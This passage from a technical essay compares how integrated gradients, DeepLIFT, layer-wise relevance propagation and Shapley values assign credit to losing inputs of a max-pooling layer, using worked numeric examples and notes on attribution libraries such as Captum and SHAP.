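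| A (5, 4, 0) | 2.125 | 0.25 | −0.375 |
| B (5, 1, 0) | 2.66 | −0.29 | −0.375 |
| C (9, 4, 0) | 6.125 | 0.125 | −0.25 |

These credits pass the presence test, since the 4 and the 0 in pool A get different amounts. They also pass the margin test, because the 4 gets twice as much in pool A as in pool C. The runner-up gets all of its credit from the reference (0, 3, 0), the only one where it starts ahead.

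The method still fails the tie test. Moving from (5, 4.99, 0) to (5, 5.01, 0) lowers the first input's credit by about 1.05, compared with 5 when the reference is zero. Nearly all of this jump comes from the reference (0, 0, 3), which gives the first two inputs the same value. The jump would disappear if no reference in the data gave two competing inputs exactly the same value. After a ReLU, however, many values are exactly zero, so equal reference values could be common.

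Passing the margin test also depends on the references. If the pattern in the references has strength 4.5 instead of 3, the runner-up's credit becomes −0.14 in pool A and −0.08 in pool C. The runner-up's value of 4 is now below its reference value in the only case where it leads, so its change lowers the output, and does so over more of the path when it loses narrowly. The loser that came closer to winning therefore gets the lower credit.

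Expected gradients may still be a better general-purpose method. It scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 synthetic-data benchmarks that Erion and colleagues used, mostly by small margins. These benchmarks test whether a method finds the inputs that matter most to a prediction, so they provide little evidence about near wins. Averaging also needs more samples to converge, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out. That article compares several kinds of reference and does not conclude which is best.

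### Why follow a straight path?

The 4 in pool A gets no credit when the reference is zero because integrated gradients raises all the inputs together. Raising the 4 to its full value first and then the 5 would give credits of (1, 4, 0). Adding up gradients along this path also satisfies completeness, so we need another reason to prefer the straight path.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight path by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values and equal references, they should get equal credit. They claimed that only the straight path guarantees this. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* reports counterexamples by other researchers, in which the path is straight when two inputs match in this way and bends when they don't. The paper adds a second axiom, that credits should not depend on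 an input's units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Among methods that use a single path along which no input reverses direction, only integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

The restriction to a single path matters because Shapley values also satisfy both axioms. They average over every order of raising the inputs one at a time, so they give the 4 in pool A some credit. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the minimum of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a reference of zero. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input 1/2.

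Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, make the same comparison at (5, 1). Integrated gradients again gives the whole output to the smaller input, which they consider reasonable if we see that input as critical. They print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, apparently by mistake, since their own definition gives each input 0.5. They consider neither method's answer obviously better. The comparison carries over to a maximum because max(a, b) = a + b − min(a, b), and under both methods an input's credit for a sum of functions is the sum of its credits for each function. At (5, 1), integrated gradients therefore gives the winner 5 − 0 = 5 and the loser 1 − 1 = 0.

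In Sundararajan and Najmi's analysis, an axiom called proportionality separates integrated gradients from Shapley values. When the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero, the axiom requires each input's credit to be proportional to its value. For example, the cube of the sum at (5, 1) is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi think the proportional split is slightly more principled.

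Proportionality is weak support for giving a losing input nothing. It applies directly only to functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs, and a maximum doesn't, since (5, 4) and (8, 1) have the same sum but different maxima. The winner-take-all result follows only when we combine proportionality with other axioms and require the same method for every function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* says that no single attribution method is likely to be best, and treats its axioms as a guide to where integrated gradients is preferable.

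Sundararajan and Najmi also argue for the straight path on practical grounds. The path starts from a black image and passes through darker copies of the photograph, whereas Shapley values require less realistic images that mix black and original pixels. For a single pool, though, uniform darkening keeps the inputs in the same order, so integrated gradients never evaluates the output with the 4 present and the 5 absent.

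## How does DeepLIFT pass credit through a max?

DeepLIFT measures how far each neuron is from its reference value, so an input can get credit even where the gradient is zero. But for a maximum, the DeepLIFT rule published in 2016 gives all the credit to the winner. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper has no rule for a maximum, but we can build one from simpler operations that it does cover. The 4 in pool A then gets a credit of either 0 or 2, depending on which of the paper's rules we apply. Two libraries that implement DeepLIFT give the 4 no credit when a pooling layer computes the maximum.

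### Credit for a change from the reference

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) uses multipliers. An input's multiplier is its credit divided by its change from the reference. The multiplier covers the whole step from the reference to the actual value, whereas a gradient covers only a tiny step around the actual value.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* shows the advantage with a two-input version of the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used. The output rises until the sum of the inputs reaches 1 and then stays flat. If both inputs go from 0 to 1, the output also goes from 0 to 1, but gradients and removing one input at a time both give each input a score of 0.

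We can write this output as 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). The value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 0.5, although its gradient is 0. Each input lowered the value inside the ReLU by 1, so it gets credit for lowering the ReLU's output by 0.5 and raising the final output by 0.5.

The 4 in pool A also scores 0 under gradients and removal. Whether DeepLIFT gives it credit depends on the multiplier we choose for the maximum.

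### The 2016 rule for a maximum

*Not Just a Black Box* gives the winner of a pool this multiplier, and every loser a multiplier of 0:

winner's multiplier = (change in the output) / (change in the winner)

The references are zero in pools A, B and C, so the winner and the output change by the same amount and the winner's multiplier is 1. The credits are (5, 0, 0), (5, 0, 0) and (9, 0, 0), which match gradient times input and fail all three tests.

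The losing input still gets no credit with a different reference. For inputs (5, 4) and reference (0, 3), the output rises by 2 from its reference value and the winning input rises by 5. The winner's multiplier is therefore 2/5, and its credit is 5 × 2/5 = 2, the whole rise in output. Integrated gradients gave the loser 0.75 for the part of the path on which it was larger.

The paper justifies the rule with a short proof that the credits sum to the change in the output. This shows that the rule is complete, but many other rules are too. For functions such as ReLU, the paper uses a multiplier equal to the output's change divided by the sum of the inputs' changes. Applying that formula to pool A would give every input a multiplier of 5/9 and produce credits of about (2.78, 2.22, 0), which also sum to 5.

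The proof also assumes that a pool has only one winner. In (5, 5, 0), both 5s equal the output, so the formula gives each 5, for a total of 10. The paper suggests using the gradient to identify the winner, which avoids this double counting as long as the software's gradients at a tie add up to 1.

One of the paper's experiments uses a network with a max-pooling layer, trained to recognise DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG. The network slides 20 filters along a sequence and then takes the maximum over every 50 positions, so only one of the 50 positions in each pool gets credit. In the sequence the paper shows, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA.

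This result doesn't support the rule for maxima, though. The reference gave a filter the same value at every position, so DeepLIFT's multipliers for the pools equaled the gradients. The improvement must have come from other layers.

### When the winner did not move

The rule fails when the output changes because of an input that is no longer the winner. Suppose the inputs are (5, 1) and the reference is (5, 7). The output fell from 7 to 5 because the second input dropped from 7 to 1. The first input is now the winner, so the rule assigns it the whole change of −2, although its value didn't change. Its multiplier would be −2/0, which is undefined. The paper's proof doesn't cover this case because it cancels the winner's change from the top and bottom of a fraction, which is valid only if that change isn't zero.

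Moving the reference slightly avoids the division by zero but doesn't fix the problem. With the reference (4.99, 7), the first input is 0.01 above its reference value, so its multiplier is −2/0.01 = −200. Its credit is −2, even though raising an input can never lower a maximum.

The large multiplier then spreads to the layers below. Suppose the rise of 0.01 came from one pixel that pushed the value up by 10 and another that pushed it down by 9.99. Their credits would be −2,000 and 1,998. These still sum to −2, so they satisfy completeness, but a heatmap would show two very strong pixels that together had almost no effect on the pool.

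### Splitting the path into segments

*Not Just a Black Box* has a better rule for maxout units, which compute several weighted sums of the same inputs and output the largest. The rule splits the straight line from the reference inputs to the actual inputs into segments, with a different weighted sum the largest on each. An input's multiplier is the average of its weights in those largest sums, weighted by segment length.

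A max pool is a maxout unit in which each weighted sum is a single input with a weight of 1. An input's multiplier is then the fraction of the path from the reference on which it is the largest. For (5, 1) with the reference (5, 7), the second input is the largest for the first third of the path, until it falls to 5. The multipliers are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. The credits are 0 × 2/3 = 0 and −6 × 1/3 = −2, so the second input, which caused the output to fall from 7 to 5, gets all the credit for that change.

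On a single pool, this is the same calculation as integrated gradients, so it gives (1.25, 0.75) for (5, 4) with the reference (0, 3), and (5, 0, 0) for pool A. Its multipliers always lie between 0 and 1, so they can't take values like −200. The paper therefore contains two rules for the same function, and they disagree whenever a different input becomes the largest along the path. The paper doesn't explain why DeepLIFT uses the cruder rule for pools.

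In a whole network, the maxout rule and integrated gradients can give different credits. In the earlier example of a bent path, integrated gradients gave the loser of (5, 4) two thirds of the credit. The maxout rule uses only the pool's reference and final values, which are the same as before, so it gives the winner all the credit. It takes less compute, because we can calculate exactly where the lead changes instead of computing gradients at many steps, but it doesn't account for how the pool's inputs changed between the two endpoints.

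### Building a maximum from a ReLU

*Not Just a Black Box* now carries a notice that it describes an older version of DeepLIFT. The newer paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drops both rules. Its conclusion lists as an open question how best to pass credit through maxima "beyond simply using the gradients". Its experiments don't address the question, because its digit classifier has no pooling layers and its DNA classifier uses average pooling.

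The paper does have rules for weighted sums and for functions with one input, such as ReLU, and these are enough to build a maximum of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For (5, 4), the difference is 1, the ReLU passes it on, and the output is 4 + 1 = 5. The Rescale rule sets the ReLU's multiplier to its change in output divided by its change in input. With a reference of zero, the credits follow in three steps:

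1. The difference x₁ − x₂ changes by 1. The first input contributes 5 to this change and the second contributes −4.
2. The ReLU's output also changes by 1, so its multiplier is 1/1 = 1. It passes on the contributions of 5 and −4 unchanged.
3. The second input also goes directly into the final sum, where it contributes 4. Its total is 4 − 4 = 0, and the first input's total is 5.

The Rescale rule therefore gives (5, 0). With other references, it reproduces the maxout rule. For example, when the input is (5, 4) and the reference is (0, 3), the ReLU's multiplier is 1/4 and the credits are (1.25, 0.75).

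The paper describes this kind of result as misleading and introduces a second rule, RevealCancel, to address it. In its example, the minimum of two inputs, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input and hides that both matter. RevealCancel separates the contributions that push a neuron up from those that push it down. It measures each group's effect with and without the other group, then averages the two measurements. In this case the first input pushes the difference up by 5 and the second pushes it down by 4.

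| Contribution | Effect on the ReLU if added first | Effect if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 5 | from 0 to 5: +5 | from 0 to 1: +1 | 3 |
| Down by 4 | from 0 to 0: 0 | from 5 to 1: −4 | −2 |

The first input gets 3. The second gets −2 through the ReLU and 4 directly, for a total of 2. RevealCancel's attributions are therefore (3, 2), which match the Shapley values because those average over the same two orders.

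We can also write the maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The difference x₂ − x₁ is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the Rescale rule gives it a multiplier of 0. Only the first input's direct contribution of 5 remains, and the credits are again (5, 0). Under RevealCancel, the second input raises the difference by 4, which adds 2 to the ReLU's output on average. The first input lowers the difference by 5, which subtracts 2 on average. The credits are therefore 5 − 2 = 3 for the first input and 2 for the second, as before.

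This agreement depends on an exception in the paper, which keeps a nonzero multiplier for a neuron whose positive and negative effects cancel. In the second version, the effects of 2 and −2 cancel, so the ReLU's total change is zero. A program that gave every unchanged neuron a multiplier of 0 would lose both effects and give (5, 0) again. The paper makes the exception to prevent this loss.

### How much RevealCancel reveals

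When the references are zero and the inputs are non-negative, RevealCancel gives the loser of two inputs half its own value and the winner the rest of the output. The credits for the first two inputs are (3, 2) in pool A, (4.5, 0.5) in pool B and (7, 2) in pool C. The third input of each pool is at its reference and gets no credit.

RevealCancel therefore passes the presence test, since the 4 and the 0 in pool A get different credits. It also passes the tie test, because when the inputs change from (5, 4.99) to (5, 5.01), the credits change only from about (2.5, 2.5) to (2.5, 2.51). But it fails the margin test, because the 4 gets a credit of 2 whether it loses to 5 or to 9. We can tell from that credit that the 4's filter responded, but not how close the 4 came to winning.

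For pools with three or more active inputs, the credit RevealCancel assigns also depends on how we compute the maximum. For (5, 4, 2), we can first take the maximum of any two inputs and then compare the result with the third.

| Pair compared first | Credit of the 5 | Credit of the 4 | Credit of the 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 and 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 and 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

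All three rows sum to 5 and describe the same function, and the pool provides no basis for choosing one of them. Even a 2 by 2 pool has four inputs, so a program would have to pick an order arbitrarily or average over several.

The evidence on whether RevealCancel suits the layers around a pool is mixed. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, RevealCancel was better than the other methods at finding which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, and switching some layers to the Rescale rule made the results worse. On DNA, though, the results were less noisy with Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only on the later, fully connected layer. The authors suspect that convolutional neurons that don't fire may be responding only to noise. The same could be true of many losing inputs, especially in a pool of 50 positions, and a rule that gives each of them some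 credit would pass that noise on to the heatmap.

### What the software does

Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, implements DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule only. Its documentation says that RevealCancel will follow in a later release. For max-pooling, its code finds the winner among the actual values and the winner among the reference values, and then compares the two outputs:

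- If the output rose from its reference, the present winner gets the whole rise.
- If the output fell, the reference's winner gets the whole fall.
- All other inputs get 0.

This fixes the failure of the 2016 rule. For (5, 1) with the reference (5, 7), the output falls by 2, and the code assigns that change to the second input, which fell by 6. Its multiplier is therefore 1/3 and its credit is −2. The code can't assign a change to an input that didn't move, because if the output rose, the input that is now largest must have risen by at least as much, and if the output fell, the input that was largest in the reference must have fallen by at least as much.

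In Captum, a losing input to a max-pooling layer can therefore never get positive credit. It gets negative credit if it was the winner in the reference and the output fell, but the amount doesn't depend on its own final value. In the last example, the second input would still get −2 if it had ended at 4.9 instead of 1.

Captum can also average DeepLIFT's credits over many references, but this doesn't show which inputs nearly won either. With the references (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the output of pool A rises by 2 each time, and the average credits are (2, 0, 0). If the 3s are replaced with 6s, the output falls by 1 each time, and each input receives the credit of −1 once. The average credit is −1/3 for every input, so the 4 that nearly won gets the same credit as the 0.

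Captum gives the losing input credit if a programmer writes the maximum as an elementwise maximum of two arrays that both depend on the network's input. The code then averages over the two orders of introducing the arrays.

| How the maximum is written | (5, 4), reference (0, 0) | (5, 4), reference (0, 3) | (5, 1), reference (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling layer | (5, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |
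| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (5, 0) | (1.25, 0.75) | (0, −2) |
| Elementwise maximum | (3, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, −2) |

The three versions compute the same output, so someone comparing heatmaps from two networks could mistake a difference in programming style for a difference in what the networks learned.

The SHAP library includes Deep SHAP, which its documentation describes as an enhanced version of DeepLIFT. According to the documentation, DeepLIFT's rules "can be chosen to approximate Shapley values". Lundberg and Lee propose such a rule for max-pooling, but SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, an older TensorFlow version of the released code, does not use it. Like Captum, it handles max-pooling layers by assigning rises to the present winner and falls to the reference's winner. It uses the Shapley split only for an elementwise maximum of two inputs. On pool A, this version of Deep SHAP gives (5, 0, 0).

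The notes to Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT* software confirm that Deep SHAP's treatment of max-pooling differs from the rule in the SHAP paper, which "does not scale well". The notes also cover a third program, DeepExplain, which uses ordinary gradients for max-pooling and can therefore violate completeness when a pool's references differ. For (5, 4) with the reference (0, 3), multiplying gradients by changes gives (5, 0), although the output rose by only 2. DeepLIFT's developers say this hasn't been a noticeable problem for them in practice.

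SHAP's code includes a check that stops the program if the sum of the credits differs from the change in the output by 0.01 or more. This check would catch DeepExplain's error, but the splits (5, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0) both pass, so a user has to read the code to find out which one SHAP uses.

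## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide credit in a pool?

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output among its inputs one layer at a time. The total credit must stay the same from layer to layer, but this doesn't determine how to divide credit within a pool, and researchers have used at least three rules. The proportional rule gives the 4 in pool A a credit of 2.22, but it gives the 4 in pool C more, even though that 4 loses by a much wider margin. If a network computes its maximum with ReLUs instead of a pooling layer, a single rule can give the 4 a credit of 0, 2 or 4, depending on the construction.

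### Relevance and its conservation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) requires each neuron to pass on exactly the credit it receives, which the method calls relevance. If neuron k passes a share R(k→i) of its relevance R(k) to each neuron i that feeds it, then Σᵢ R(k→i) = R(k). The total in every layer is therefore the output f(x). This differs slightly from completeness, which requires the credits to add up to the change in output from a reference. For (5, 4) with the reference (0, 3), integrated gradients divides 2 points, but relevance propagation divides 5, because its user doesn't choose a reference. In pools A, B and C the references are zero, so both methods divide the same total.

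Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone doesn't make a division unique or even meaningful. Suppose one input adds 3 to a sum and another subtracts 1, so the output is 2. We could divide the 2 according to the absolute size of the contributions, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. The total is right, but an input that lowered the output gets positive credit. Their basic rule for weighted sums keeps the signs:

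R(k→i) = R(k) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the value of input i and wᵢₖ is its weight. In the example, the credits are now 3 and −1. A max-pooling layer has no weights to put into this formula, so it needs a separate rule.

### Three rules for a pool

Suppose a pool has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and its output has relevance R.

- The winner-take-all rule gives R to the winner and 0 to every loser. Bach and colleagues used this rule, according to Montavon and colleagues.
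- The proportional rule gives input j a credit of R × xⱼ / (x₁ + … + xₙ). Montavon and colleagues recommend it.
- The average rule gives every input R/n, as if the layer had taken an average. The innsight package offers it as an option, to avoid the many zeros that winner-take-all produces.

If the pool's output is also the network's output, R is the maximum, and the credits are as follows.

| Pool | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Average |
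|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 4, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (2.78, 2.22, 0) | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) |
| B (5, 1, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (4.17, 0.83, 0) | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) |
| C (9, 4, 0) | (9, 0, 0) | (6.23, 2.77, 0) | (3, 3, 3) |

The average rule is hard to defend here. It gives a third of the credit to an input of 0, where the filter detected nothing, and it gives the same shares in pool A and pool B. It passes the tie test just because the input values affect the credit only through their maximum. It also differs from the basic rule applied to a real average-pooling layer, where every weight is 1/n, the weights cancel, and each input's share is proportional to its value. The proportional rule therefore divides credit for a maximum as if it were a sum or an average.

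The proportional rule passes the presence test because the 4 and the 0 in pool A get different credits. It also passes the tie test because equal inputs get equal credit and small changes to the inputs change the credits only slightly. The rule requires non-negative inputs, which a ReLU guarantees. For the pool (5, −4), the inputs sum to 1, so the rule would give credits of 25 and −20.

A fourth rule differs from winner-take-all only when two or more inputs tie for the maximum. Razzaq and Zhao (2025), in *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, use it in a network that predicts how much longer a ball bearing will last. Inputs that equal the maximum share the relevance equally, and all others get 0, so the pool (5, 5, 0) gets (2.5, 2.5, 0). Exact ties are plausible in this network because one of its inputs is a drawing of the vibration signal on a blank background,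 and a filter gives the same value throughout a blank area. The rule doesn't split relevance between near ties, so lowering the second input by 0.01, to make the pool (5, 4.99, 0), changes the result to (5, 0, 0).

Software generally defaults to winner-take-all. Innsight uses it unless the user switches to the average rule. Captum's code for relevance propagation applies a version of the basic rule to max-pooling layers through the gradient, which is zero for every losing input. Zennit, another PyTorch library for relevance propagation, uses the ordinary gradient for these layers, so the losing inputs again get no credit. Anyone who wants the proportional rule will probably have to add it.

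### Why a worse loss earns more credit

The 4 gets 2.22 under the proportional rule when it loses to a 5 and 2.77 when it loses to a 9. This is the wrong direction for the margin test. When a winner M beats a single active loser x, the loser's credit is

M × x / (M + x)

For x = 4, the credit is 2 at an exact tie, 2.22 against a 5, 2.77 against a 9 and 3.85 against a 100. It is lowest at the tie and approaches 4 as the winner grows. The 4's share of the credit falls from 0.44 in pool A to 0.31 in pool C, but the total to be divided rises from 5 to 9, which more than makes up for the smaller share.

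In a larger network, the relevance that reaches a pool needn't equal its output. If pools A and C each received 10 points from the layers above, the 4 would get 4.44 in pool A and 3.08 in pool C, which is the right order. But the two pools are unlikely to receive equal relevance in most cases. Montavon and colleagues argue that, under the rule they favour for weighted sums, a neuron's relevance is its value times a roughly constant factor. When a pool's output rises from 5 to 9, its relevance then rises by roughly the same proportion, and the 4's credit rises too.

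If we compare shares instead of credits, the result depends on how many other losers there are. Suppose a pool has 50 positions, like the one in the DNA network used in the first DeepLIFT paper. If one input is 5, one is 4 and the other 48 are each 1, the inputs sum to 57.

| Inputs | Credit for each | Credit for the group | Share for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 9% |
| The 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 7% |
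| The 48 inputs of 1 | 0.09 | 4.21 | 84% |

The inputs of 1 receive most of the credit, although each would have to rise by more than 4 to affect the output. The 4 is still 1 below the maximum, but its share has dropped from 44% to 7%. If the 1s are noise, most of the credit the pool passes down to the pixels is for noise. A steeper weighting, such as softmax, would move credit back toward the largest inputs.

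The ratio between two credits is more reliable. The 4 gets 0.8 times as much credit as the 5, both in pool A and in the pool of 50, and 0.44 times as much as the 9 in pool C. These ratios equal the closeness score 1 − margin/M, so the proportional rule does preserve how close the 4 came to winning, but we can recover this only by comparing credits within a pool. A heatmap doesn't show these ratios because each pixel sums credit from many pools and filters.

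### Continuity as a reason to share

Montavon and colleagues justify the proportional rule by continuity, the requirement behind the tie test that credits shouldn't jump when the inputs hardly change. They measure violations by the largest value of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

over all pairs of different inputs x and x′. The top adds up the absolute changes in all the credits, and the bottom is the ordinary distance between the inputs.

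When the inputs move from (5, 4.99) to (5, 5.01), the total change in credit under winner-take-all is about 500 times the change in input. Halving the step would roughly double this ratio, which has no upper limit. Under the proportional rule, the credits change by about 0.01 in total, so the ratio is 0.5.

Continuity rules out winner-take-all but does little to determine what should replace it. The average rule is also continuous, as is a rule that gives all the credit to the first input in the window. Montavon and colleagues therefore pair continuity with selectivity, which requires that the inputs with the strongest impact on the output receive the most relevance. Neither requirement is defined in terms of margins, so a continuous rule can still give a loser more credit for losing by more, as the proportional rule does.

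### Building the maximum from ReLUs

To illustrate continuity, Montavon and colleagues don't use a pooling layer. They take a network of ReLUs that computes the maximum of two non-negative numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂))

The first two terms add up to half the difference between the inputs, and the third is half their sum. For (5, 4), this is 0.5 + 0 + 4.5 = 5.

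They compare three methods on this network. The squared gradient and gradient times input both jump where x₁ = x₂. Relevance propagation with their preferred rule changes smoothly, and they report a similar contrast when a digit moves across the view of a trained classifier. The preferred rule is a variant of the basic rule that ignores negative weights:

R(k→i) = R(k) × aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the inputs (5, 4), this positive-weights rule works as follows.

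1. The output neuron has a relevance of 5. Its three inputs contributed 0.5, 0 and 4.5, so they receive those amounts.
2. The neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a relevance of 0.5. Only x₁ has a positive weight there, so x₁ gets all of it.
3. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a relevance of 4.5. It divides this in the ratio 5 to 4, so x₁ gets 2.5 and x₂ gets 2.
4. The totals are 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 for the winner and 2 for the loser.

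In general, if x₁ is the winner, the difference neuron has a relevance of (x₁ − x₂)/2, all of which goes to x₁. The sum neuron has a relevance of (x₁ + x₂)/2, of which x₁ gets x₁/2 and x₂ gets x₂/2. The credits are therefore

winner: x₁ − x₂/2, loser: x₂/2

These credits match those from RevealCancel and the Shapley values, so they also fail the margin test. For pool A, they differ from the proportional rule's (2.78, 2.22), even though the same paper recommends both rules and both are continuous.

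Montavon and colleagues derive the positive-weights rule by choosing a reference for each neuron. They hold the inputs with negative weights fixed and shrink those with positive weights until the neuron's output reaches zero. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (5, 4), x₁ drops from 5 to 4, so the reference is (4, 4). Only x₁ gets credit because only x₁ has changed. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), both inputs shrink to zero, so the reference is (0, 0). The method therefore uses a reference in every neuron, even though the user never chooses one, and the reference for x₂ is 4 in the first neuron and 0 in the second.

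The same derivation would not produce the proportional rule for a pool. If we shrink all the inputs of a maximum together, the maximum reaches zero only when every input does, and only the winner has a nonzero gradient along the way. The winner would therefore get all the credit. Continuity is the only justification for the proportional rule.

### One maximum, three answers

There are shorter ways to build a maximum from ReLUs, including the two analyzed earlier with DeepLIFT's rules. For the inputs (5, 4), the positive-weights rule assigns credit differently in each construction.

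| How the network computes the maximum | Basic rule | Positive-weights rule |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (5, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Network of half-differences and half-sum | (5, 0) | (3, 2) |

In x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the ReLU outputs 0, so all 5 points go directly to x₁. In x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), 4 points go directly to x₂ and the remaining point goes through the ReLU to x₁, so the losing input gets four times as much credit as the winner.

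This happens because the positive-weights rule ignores the minus sign in front of x₂. The basic rule, like DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, takes the sign into account. It gives (5, 0) for all three constructions because, in ReLU networks without biases, it produces the same credits as gradient times input, and the gradient depends only on the function.

Under the positive-weights rule, both short constructions give the input outside the ReLU its full value and the other input only the amount by which it exceeds that value, or nothing if it doesn't. A tie of (5, 5) is divided into (5, 0) or (0, 5), depending on which input the programmer wrote first. Both ways of dividing credit are continuous, so continuity doesn't guarantee equal treatment of equal inputs. Averaging the two formulas gives exactly the network that Montavon and colleagues use, whose symmetry makes its answer look fair. For inputs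 of (5, 4), its credits of (3, 2) are the average of (5, 0) and (1, 4).

Sundararajan and colleagues object to this kind of dependence because they require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Every way of writing the maximum computes the same function, so a difference between 0 and 4 for the same loser must come from the implementation. The objection doesn't rule out credit for losers in general. RevealCancel, for example, credited the loser and gave the same attributions, (3, 2), for both of the short constructions.

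Defenders of relevance propagation can reply that people use it to explain a particular trained network, not an abstract function, and that in this network the maximum is a pooling layer with one fixed rule. Montavon and colleagues describe the method as making explicit use of the network's structure, so some dependence on that structure is intended. They also treat the choice of rule as partly empirical. They advise using the method on kinds of networks where it has worked before, and choosing among rules by checking how quickly the output falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Rules from this family still do well on such checks. In *Playing the Network Backward*, they led the comparison on two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

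This reply is reasonable if the goal is to find which part of a photograph matters. It is less convincing as a way to decide how much credit the 4 deserves, because a test on whole images can favour a rule without showing that it credits a losing input correctly. Montavon and colleagues avoid the problem by recommending sum-pooling or average-pooling layers over max-pooling in networks that people intend to explain.

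### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* describes gradients and much of relevance propagation as two-player games on the network's graph. Play begins at the output and moves backward until it stops or reaches an input. At a weighted sum, the current player moves to a preceding neuron at random, with probabilities that depend on the neurons' contributions. If the connection's weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. A neuron's credit is the weighted frequency of visits on one player's turns minus that on the other's.

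At a max-pooling layer, the player moves deterministically to the input with the largest value, so the framework gives that input all the credit. If several inputs tie, the player picks the one with the lowest index. The framework's two games, one reproducing gradients and the other a family of relevance rules, both treat pools this way. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a maximum already selects a single input in the forward direction. Although the paper comes partly from the same Berlin institutes as the work of Bach and Montavon, it does not adopt the proportional rule.

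The framework has optional settings that change the credits, but they act outside the pooling layer. One makes players avoid neurons whose values are uncertain, and another smooths the decision at each ReLU. A temperature setting controls how strongly players favour large contributions, but only at weighted sums.

Another setting averages the heatmaps of many transformed copies of an image, which could give a loser credit indirectly. Montavon and colleagues recommend a similar average over slightly shifted copies to reduce noise. Suppose a feature map has the row (5, 4, 0, 0) and the layer splits it into pools of two, so the 4 loses to the 5. If the row shifts one place to the right, the pools become (0, 5) and (4, 0), and the 4 wins. When the next layer adds up the pools, winner-take-all gives the 4 a credit of 0 in the original and 4 in the shifted copy, for an average of 2. The average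 would still be 2 if the 5 were a 9, because the 4 gets credit for being the largest value in its pool in the shifted copy, regardless of how close it was to the winner in the original.

Extending the temperature setting to pools would make it more useful. At a weighted sum, it makes the probability of each move proportional to the contribution raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. If we treat a pool's inputs as contributions with a weight of 1, a temperature of 1 gives the proportional rule, temperatures close to 0 give winner-take-all, and very high temperatures divide the credit almost equally among the inputs above zero.

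| Temperature applied to the pool | Credit of the 4 in pool A | Credit of the 4 in pool C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 2.22 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.48 |
| 0.4 | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| Close to 0 (winner-take-all) | 0 | 0 |

At any temperature above zero and up to 0.5, the loser's credit falls as the winner's lead grows, so the rule passes the margin test as well as the other two. A temperature in this range would also reduce the dilution by weak losers. In the pool of 50 positions, a temperature of 0.4 gives the 48 inputs of 1 about 35% of the credit instead of 84%. The choice of temperature is still a judgment, because it determines how close to the winner an input must be for its loss to count as narrow.

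## What do Shapley values give each input of a max?

An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output when the inputs arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order. In pool A, the credits are (3, 2, 0). The 4 also gets a credit of 2 in pool C, where it loses by much more, so the margin can't be determined from its credit alone. With references of zero, however, the margin equals the winner's credit minus the runner-up's.

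### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way for players in a cooperative game to divide what they earn together. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, write it as an average over orders. Let S be the set of inputs that come before input i in some order, and let v(S) be the output when only those inputs are present. Input i then adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and its credit is the average of this gain over all n! orders of the n inputs:

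credit of i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Unlike a man missing from a quiz, a pool input always has a value, so "absent" needs a definition. The simplest is to set an absent input to its reference value. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley. With references of zero, the six orders of pool A's inputs give these gains.

| Order of arrival | Gain from the 5 | Gain from the 4 | Gain from the 0 |
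|---|---|---|---|
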